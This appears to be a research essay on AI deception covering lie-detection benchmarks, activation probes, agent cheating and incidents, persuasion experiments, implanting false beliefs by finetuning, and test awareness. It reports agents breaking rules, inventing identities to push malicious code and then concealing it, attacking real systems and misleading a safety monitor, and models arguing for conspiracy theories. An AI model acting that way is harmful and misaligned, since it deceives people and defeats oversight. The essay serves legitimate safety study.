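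The models tested are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases and Grok 2 in 63.0%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Earlier "truthfulness" tests mostly measured accuracy, so they would have made these models look more honest. When people labelled 150 cases, they agreed with the automatic verdicts 86.4% of the time.

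This is good evidence for conditions 1 and 2. For condition 3, Ren and colleagues rely on scenarios they wrote so that someone could plausibly use the output to mislead. They don't check the model's intention. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure, which include requests to continue a draft containing falsehoods and to produce disinformation. A user who asks for disinformation knows it is false, so the model is helping him lie to others rather than lying to him. The benchmark covers only false statements, so an assistant that said nothing while Bob walked to the empty drawer would pass.

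Cooney, Africa and Irving built a later test set, Varied Deception, at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). It uses trivia questions that a model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, then adds one of 64 prompts that encourage lying or one of 64 that encourage honesty. In *Did you lie?* (2026), they warn that a model told to play a role may sincerely adopt the false belief while playing it. The model's neutral answer would then not show what it believed when it gave the false one.

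### Looking for lies in the activations

Cooney and colleagues used these questions to compare four lie detectors on 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. One detector is a language model that reads the tested model's written reasoning. Another uses the probabilities that the tested model assigns to "yes" and "no" when asked follow-up questions. The other two are probes, one of which is trained on conversations that include the question of whether the model has just lied.

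All four worked better on more capable models when the lies were prompted. But a model that lies because a prompt tells it to may differ from one that learned to lie in training, and the second kind is harder to test because training may have changed what it believes. If we train a model to call the sky green, it may come to believe that the sky is green, or it may produce the words as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

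They therefore trained 13 models of their own and checked the hidden beliefs. One model learned to assume that its user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When translating "I went to the bakery" into French, it chose the feminine form *allée* and cited the user's gender in its reasoning. When asked directly, it reasoned that it knew the user's gender but should deny knowing it, and then did so. The translation is strong evidence for condition 1, because the belief guides an unrelated task. Condition 3 is less certain, since the model may be following a learned rule about what to say without aiming to influence what the user believes.

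The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it does not flag. Random guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| The three that do not read the reasoning | 0.81 to 0.85 | 0.50, 0.52 and 0.65 |
| The one that reads the reasoning | not compared here | 0.82 |

The best score overstates how well its detector works, because Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though the detectors may still help as one tool among several. They also found a calibration error in the code behind a well-known result. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies with a 1% false alarm rate, but it caught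 73.2% after the error was corrected.

Other findings from 2026 differ on how general the signal is. According to *Rift* (2026), a detector built on one family of models can recognise deception in two others, and in several languages, even after the researchers lengthened the honest prompts to match the lying ones. However, those lies were prompted, and Cooney and colleagues' detectors also did well on prompted lies. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), probes built for particular types of deception ranked among the top three for their own type in only 8 of 16 cases. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that many lie-detecting probes fail when the true answer differs from the one the user expects.

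The hardest lie to detect may be a model's false claim that it doesn't know something, because an honest model can use the same words. Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers, includes models that deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions, even though they have been shown to know them. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) report that the benchmark's standard probe scored 0.12 on these lies with Llama 3.3 70B. The score is the chance that the probe rates a random lie as more likely to be deceptive than a random honest answer, so this probe got the order wrong 88% of the time.

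A detector can also do well here just by recognizing how the lies are worded. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge, so flagging every denial scores 0.916 without looking inside the model. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared 78 lies with 112 honest answers, where every answer in both groups was "I do not know the answer." On this comparison, detectors built from the difference between deceptive and honest role-play did no better on Llama than directions chosen at random, which means they had mostly been responding to the wording.

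The researchers then looked for knowledge instead of deception. They took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details about real places, and followed each with the same denial of knowing the answer. They used the difference in activations between the two sets as a signal that the model knows the answer. This signal separated lies from identical honest denials on two of four models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth. The method tests condition 1 directly, and the transcript supplies condition 2, but a model could know an answer and deny knowing it out of habit.

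With cutoffs that wrongly flagged 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors caught more than 47% of the lies on any model. Even at that rate, if one answer in a hundred were a lie, only about a third of the flagged answers would be lies. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports cases where finding a signal of deception did not make it possible to control the behaviour.

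### What agents have done without being told to deceive

Benchmarks create the pressure to lie, but AISI has also recorded what agents did while working on other tasks. In its cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters without breaking the rules of the exercise. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model tested sometimes tried to break the rules. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates, which ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with 475 runs per model.

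The models' answers after cheating are more relevant to deception than the cheating itself, because breaking a rule isn't deception and AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying any intent to deceive. When asked whether they had done anything suspicious, the models did not reliably mention the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often said it was allowed, which AISI thinks may reflect a real misunderstanding. If so, condition 1 isn't met and the answer was an honest error. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. If that model later said the action was allowed, that would be much better evidence of a lie, but the overall rates don't show how often this happened.

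The August findings come closer to deception. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models with internet access. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure a real maintainer to approve the code. After someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

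Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It had made up the identities, so it had the information that they were false, and they could help only if the maintainer believed they were real. Conditions 1 to 3 are therefore more plausible here than in any of the benchmarks. Condition 4 was not met, at least for the maintainer, so this was an attempted deception.

The main doubt is whether the agent knew its actions were real. AISI can't yet tell when it did and when it thought they were part of a fictional test. If it thought the maintainer was fictional too, it wasn't trying to convince a real person. Some prompts also wrongly implied that there was no permitted solution, although agents went beyond their task in some runs where there was one.

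Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* quotes two researchers who draw different lessons. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says that people asked an AI system to hack and it hacked, so talk of "going rogue" hides the human decisions involved. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, is more struck that agents from several developers repeatedly took routes nobody had authorised. Mitchell's point bears on who is responsible, but it doesn't rule out that the invented people were a deception, since an agent can deceive someone while doing what it was asked.

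Omissions are harder to judge. Suppose a missing file blocks part of a model's work, and the model doesn't mention this in its report to the user. The report may suggest that the work is complete, which would meet condition 2. But the omission alone doesn't show whether the model still had a record of the obstacle when it wrote the report, or whether it left the obstacle out to mislead the user. If telling the model to report obstacles made such omissions rarer, that would suggest poor reporting habits somewhat more than a settled aim to mislead, though a model with such an aim might also obey a direct instruction.

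### What listeners come to believe

Unlike the tests above, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people believe what a model tells them. Its four experiments involved 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a language model instructed to argue for or against it, and rated their belief again. A fact-check classified about nine in ten of the theories as false.

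The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it. The difference in size between the two effects was not statistically significant. Very large changes were more common in the direction of the truth. When the model argued against the theory, 16% of people moved 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory. GPT-4o with its safeguards in place produced similar average changes.

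People's trust in AI also rose slightly more when it had misled them. On a seven-point scale, trust rose by 0.52 after conversations promoting the theory and by 0.37 after those arguing against it. Participants rated the misleading model's arguments as stronger and its manner as more collaborative, and nothing in the experience warned them that they were being deceived. They had chosen theories they found partly credible, so a model that agreed with them may just have been more pleasant to talk to.

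In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The average increase in belief fell by roughly two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while arguing against the theories still reduced belief by 11.0 points. Part of this drop came from conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory, and often argued against it. But even when it did argue for the theory, it was only 64% as persuasive as the ordinary version.

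The instruction also provides evidence about condition 1. With it, the share of clearly false claims in conversations promoting a theory fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, so the model could often tell which claims were false and had been making them anyway. Condition 3 is met only in a qualified sense, because the aim of convincing people came from the researchers' prompt. The experiments therefore show how a model can affect people's beliefs when asked to, but do not show whether it would try unasked.

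Accurate claims can mislead too. Among the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, those promoting a theory still raised belief in it by about 11 points in the first two experiments and 5 in the third. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, and a detector of false statements would miss it.

The fourth experiment used newer models with their normal safeguards and gave them permission to invent evidence.

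| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | When arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

A fourth model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theories even when told to promote them, and belief in them fell by 14.0 points. Only 3.6% of its claims were false. A model's training can therefore prevent this kind of deception without special instructions, although the other three companies' safeguards did not prevent it.

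The false beliefs were also easy to reverse. After the first experiment, the researchers told people that the model had misled them, and its false claims were rebutted in a second conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. But people were corrected immediately by someone who knew exactly which claims were false, and they did not have to notice the deception themselves.

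## When an AI system is the one misled

An AI system can be in Bob's position as well as Ann's. It learns most of what it knows about its situation from other people's words, and it often can't check them directly. It can form false beliefs in several ways, only some of which involve deception.

| Source of the false picture | Example | Is it deception? |
|---|---|---|
| A user's false claim | Bob tells an assistant that the key is in the drawer. | Only if he knows it is gone. Otherwise it is an honest error. |
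| Another agent's lie | A player in a game denies being the impostor. | Yes, if the model believes it. |
| A test presented as real | Testers invent a company, its staff and their e-mails. | Yes, if they want the model to take these for real and it does. |
| Real surroundings presented as a test | An operator says that the model has no internet access, but it has. | Only if the operator knows better. |
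| Training on a falsehood | Researchers train a model on articles that give the wrong oven temperature for cakes. | Disputable |

Implanting a false belief in a model is hard to classify. The researchers know that the belief is false and want the model to hold it, so they meet the intention requirement for deception. But Mahon also requires a deceiver to work through evidence, and editing a model's weights directly is more like overwriting its memory. Training it on thousands of false articles is closer to giving it evidence, except that the model can't check who wrote them. It seems safest to record implanted beliefs separately, as with withholding.

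### Talking a model out of a correct answer

Suppose an assistant correctly says that the key is gone, and Bob argues until it agrees that the key is in the drawer. It may now believe him, or it may just be giving in.

*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) describes experiments that used persuasive arguments on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. The experiments combined four types of appeal with seven persuasion strategies. Even without any of these strategies, the arguments could move the model from a correct answer to chosen misinformation. To check that the belief had changed, the researchers asked the original question again without the persuasion.

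That check is hard to interpret. A conversation doesn't alter a model's weights, so if the prompt contained none of the argument, a different answer could only be due to chance. If the prompt contained some of it, the model might still have been giving in.

According to the research review in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), larger models and models trained to reason are harder to persuade, and how easily a model is persuaded also depends on the topic. But nobody could correct the mistakes of a model that never gave way. Like van Ditmarsch's sceptical hearer, it would keep whatever it believed first. Some researchers therefore look for ways to help models tell good arguments from misleading ones.

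### Models as victims in hidden-role games

In games such as Mafia and *Among Us*, a few players secretly work against the rest, who try to identify them by talking and watching. Researchers can rate a model in each role to measure its skill at deceiving separately from its skill at detecting deception.

*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models built for reasoning were often excellent at deceiving but lagged at detecting deception. Other studies found similar gaps in Avalon, Werewolf and Hoodwinked. The games may explain part of the gap, because an impostor knows who the impostors are and everyone else has to work it out. Comparing models only with others in the same role removes this advantage in information.

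Another way to measure deception separately from detection is to keep the detector fixed. In *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026), a language model reads the transcript of a Mafia game and names the two players it takes to be the mafia. It is scored on naming at least one of them correctly and on naming both. The less often it is right, the better the mafia hid. Running the same detector on games between people gives a human baseline.

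A rating for "deception" may measure general ability. *SocialGym* (2026) rated ten models on 18 competitive games and calculated a separate rating for each skill. The deception ratings put 43 of the 45 pairs of models in the same order as the overall ratings did, and GPT-5-mini came first in every skill except coordination. One game can count towards several skills, and the six hidden-role games alone reproduced the overall ranking, so the ratings can't show that deceiving is a separate skill.

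The rules of these games state that some players are lying. Unlike Bob, a model that loses had been warned of deception but failed to work out who was lying. A model that does well at Mafia might therefore still trust a false e-mail in the middle of an ordinary task.

### Putting a false belief in by training

The most thorough way to mislead a model is to change what it has learned. Researchers do this to study how a model would behave if something were true, and to build models with known hidden beliefs for testing detection methods.

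Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, asked how deep such beliefs go. Their main method, synthetic document finetuning, has three steps:

1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the false fact is true, with supporting background and consequences.
2. Have a language model write many kinds of document that fit this world, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, and then revise them.
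3. Train the model on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the ordinary pages, it tends to bring up the false fact in answer to unrelated questions.

They compared this with two other methods. One used the best of 20 system prompts written to be as convincing as possible. The other edited the weights directly to replace one stated fact with another. Most of the tests used Llama 3.3 70B.

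One of the false facts was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. A model that had merely memorised this sentence could repeat it, so Slocum and colleagues looked for three further signs of belief.

The first test was whether the model used the false fact in its reasoning. The tasks were to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at a given temperature. Models that had learned the fact from documents or a prompt mostly reasoned as if it were true, while directly edited models mostly did not.

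The researchers then tested whether the belief survived a challenge. They told the models that someone had just trained them on something false and that they should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked the models to find the errors in a text that asserted the false fact, and had another model argue against the belief for four turns. The prompted models often gave up the belief, but the document-trained models mostly kept it and often tried to convince their opponent by citing details from the invented world.

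Finally, they applied an ordinary truth probe to the activations. It classified the implanted claims as true, and the facts those claims had replaced as false, after both document training and prompting. The probe therefore gave similar results for beliefs that collapsed under pressure and beliefs that didn't. In a stricter test on a smaller model, they searched for any direction in the activations that separated implanted falsehoods from truths, including true facts implanted in the same way. This test did distinguish document training from prompting, and its results depended on how plausible the falsehood was.

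| Type of falsehood | Example | After document training |
|---|---|---|
| Recent event the model can't know about | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025. | The strict probes couldn't detect any of these. |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022. | The strict probes missed three out of five. |
| Technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air. | The belief mostly survived challenges, but the strict probes detected it. |
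| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law. | The belief was fragile, and the strict probes detected it. |

The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text, so a yes or no answer to whether it believed the law would be misleading. A successful probe doesn't prove disbelief either. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe partly detected words expressing surprise, which were more common in the synthetic documents than in ordinary web pages.

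With another model, Qwen3-32B, none of four ways of increasing the amount of reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, consistently weakened the implanted beliefs. In one case, the model's reasoning included the fact that 350°F was common advice, but its final answer was still 450°F. An agent like Bob can't find his false belief by examining his beliefs one at a time, and here even a warning that one of them was false made little difference.

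Training on documents requires a new run for every set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model that would believe any fact placed in a marked slot in its prompt. Each training document followed a slot containing that document's fact. They included some true facts so that the model would not learn to treat whatever was in the slot as false.

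An answer counted as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions about facts not used in training, Qwen3-8B did this 9% of the time before this training, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after training on 10,000. One false fact was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and a test question asked for an itinerary for visitors to Canada's capital that allowed for the altitude.

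Under repeated challenges, the model abandoned these beliefs more easily than those from separate training runs. Further training rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning the slot. This raised the scores, but it may only have taught the model to hide where the fact came from. Sutradhar and Roger therefore searched the activations for words such as "false" and "wrong". The untrained model's activations pointed towards such words when the slot held a falsehood, but the trained model's did so no more for a falsehood than for a true fact.

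They do not claim that the model believed what it was told about its own situation, such as whether it was in a test. For facts of this kind, they measured only whether its behaviour changed. In their first trials, putting such a fact in the slot did not clearly work better than writing it in an ordinary prompt.

### Real systems that models took for a simulation

Between January and the summer of 2026, models made by Anthropic broke into real computer systems during four cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, a model had to find a hidden string on a fictional company's machine. Anthropic explained in July that the model's prompt had described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. But the internet connection was open because of a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding with the company that built the exercises.

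Nobody deceived the models, because Anthropic believed what it told them. In the separate incident that AISI reported, by contrast, the testers had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes.

In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment of the four incidents, for which it re-ran three of the models from chosen points with edited evidence to see what would have stopped them.

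| Model | How it described its surroundings | What it did | What stopped it in re-runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | A simulated internet | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used a leaked password to enter a company's database | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet |
| Internal research model | A sealed replica of the internet | Broke into an unrelated system | Reasoning that began with a statement that the target was real |
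| Opus 4.7 | A real company taking part in the exercise | Downloaded user records and deleted an account | A note from the operator forbidding access |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Machines belonging to the exercise | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's details | No re-runs |

Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that its surroundings were real. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result it had received, one at a time and without the surrounding context, and the copies judged 79% to be signs of a real system. During the exercise, the model had described only 1% that way. It called 72% part of a simulation and didn't classify the rest. The comparison isn't quite even, because Anthropic asked the copies whether each result looked real but didn't ask the model this during the exercise. However, that difference can't explain why the model so often called the results simulated.

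The model could distinguish the real internet from a simulated one. At one point it wrote that a registration page "smells like the REAL internet" and that uploading the package to the real site would be wrong. One step later it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated, and when security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted characters. If a simulation could contain anything, no observation counts against it, just as no series of low offers would look unusual from a sender who might be choosing at random. Many of the model's training tasks had been simulations, which may have made it too ready to accept this explanation.

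In July, Anthropic concluded that the models attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the simulation. It now says it relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. When it added evidence of a real system just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload, the share of re-runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. If a belief is a state that guides action, the belief that the targets were simulated was at best part of what guided these actions.

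Other results suggest that the model was partly making excuses. It admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. Tools for interpreting its activations also detected signs of "this is real" in 19% of the steps where it called its surroundings simulated. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tools can produce false explanations. It found no sign that the model was knowingly dishonest.

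A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next step, but only 40% if three steps came in between. A doubt that an agent has considered and set aside may therefore do little to protect it later.

The other models went wrong in different ways. The research model spent a long time testing whether its internet was real and reached the wrong answer, as it did in 75% of re-runs. It stopped when it recognised a company's name, but in re-runs from that point it stopped only 5.5% of the time. Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real but wrongly assumed it had permission, so checking only whether it knew its target was real would have missed the mistake. It claimed to have permission in 75% of its answers, but when Anthropic asked who had granted it, the model conceded every time that nobody had.

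Mythos 5's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, itself a language model. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the reasoning persuaded it that nothing was real. When Anthropic showed it only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. Nothing suggests that Mythos 5 wrote its reasoning to fool the monitor, so it probably misinformed the monitor unintentionally. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

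### How often models recognise a test

A model may also correctly identify its surroundings as fake. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 records into tests and real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. A 2025 study reported scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks in which models act as agents.

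These figures depend on the questions used and on which model wrote the replies in the records. Questions that work well for one model can lower another's score by up to 0.08, and every model judged Claude Opus 4.5's replies to be the most like real use.

Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking of it unprompted, and models may notice without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites AISI's results for two successive models:

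| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being in a test without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

Someone who read only the models' unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer one was less aware. Activations are another source of evidence. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple probe could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined, scoring above 0.7 at the best layer. The models may not use this information, however.

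If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, testing can understate how often it breaks rules in real use. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 20% of the situations it takes to be real and 2% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will see violations in 5.6% of runs (0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20%). If it never mistakes real use for a test, the rate in real use is 20%, more than three times as high.

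The error can also go the other way. Suppose the two rates are reversed, so that the model breaks rules more often when it classifies a situation as unreal. Testers will then see a rate of 16.4%, while the true rate will be 2% if the model always recognises real use. In one part of their study, Li and colleagues had six models judge records of real coding work, and about half of the verdicts were "test". Asking the question may have made that verdict more likely. If the models classified real work as a test just as often without being asked, the true rate in this example would be 11%.

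Anthropic faced this problem when it rebuilt the Mythos 5 exercise as an actual simulation. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly saying that their surroundings were simulated. The test can't show whether they would also have called the real internet a simulation, the mistake that made Mythos 5 dangerous.

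### Should people deceive AI systems at all?

The argument for deceiving models in tests rests on such results. People need to know what a model will do when it thinks its actions have consequences, and they can't find out by letting it cause real harm. If a model recognises that a company in the scenario is invented, its response shows only how it behaves when it thinks it is being tested. Realistic scenarios and implanted beliefs let researchers see how it would act in situations they can't safely create. If a test fails to identify a dangerous model, that model could harm people outside the test.

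Some tests rely less on invented material. Marcus Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took real conversations, removed the last reply and had the model under test write a new one. The user's request is real, although nobody is waiting for the answer. This method can't easily create rare or dangerous situations, and Li and colleagues found that the conversations still contain traces of the model that wrote the earlier replies.

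The main argument against deceiving AI systems is that people may one day need a system to believe them. For example, a company might offer a system something in return for revealing that its goals differ from the company's. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* argues that the system would have good reason to doubt the offer. People routinely lie to AI systems in tests, and developers control much of what those systems see and believe. The system might therefore be unable to tell an honest offer from a test of how it responds to offers.

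Lukas Finnveden has proposed that companies adopt a public honesty policy. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* describes one version, in which a company announces a string of text and uses it only in messages it has verified to be honest. Future models would learn about the string in training. The company would block outsiders from using it and would promise never to deceive a model about which string is real. The piece also proposes that people should not deceive AI systems about the kinds of things on which they might want to make honest deals.

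These policies would still allow most tests. A tester could invent a company and its e-mails as long as the string didn't appear. Tests that include a false offer of a deal create the sharpest conflict, because developers have reason to learn how a model would respond, but each such test makes a real offer less believable.

A sceptic could reply that a company gains nothing by keeping its promises. If a fake offer would get the same behaviour from the system with fewer resources, a self-interested company would make the fake offer, and a clever system would expect it to. A public policy helps only if breaking it would harm the company, for example by damaging its reputation with later models or with the people who check on it. Implanted beliefs strengthen the objection, since a company that can train a model to believe false facts might also train it to trust a false promise.

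AI systems may also have interests of their own, though nobody knows. If they don't, deceiving them wrongs nobody directly. In case they do, the Redwood essay proposes compensating them for harms they suffer as a result of helping people, especially where deception kept them from weighing those harms for themselves. This would allow deceptive tests to continue. The essay leaves open what would count as a harm to such a system and what compensation it would value.

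Honesty would not have prevented Anthropic's incidents. Its staff believed the exercises had no internet access, so they could have attached an honesty string to that statement in good faith. The models would then have had even more reason to dismiss evidence to the contrary. A company that wants its systems to rely on what it tells them has to check that its statements are true as well as sincere.
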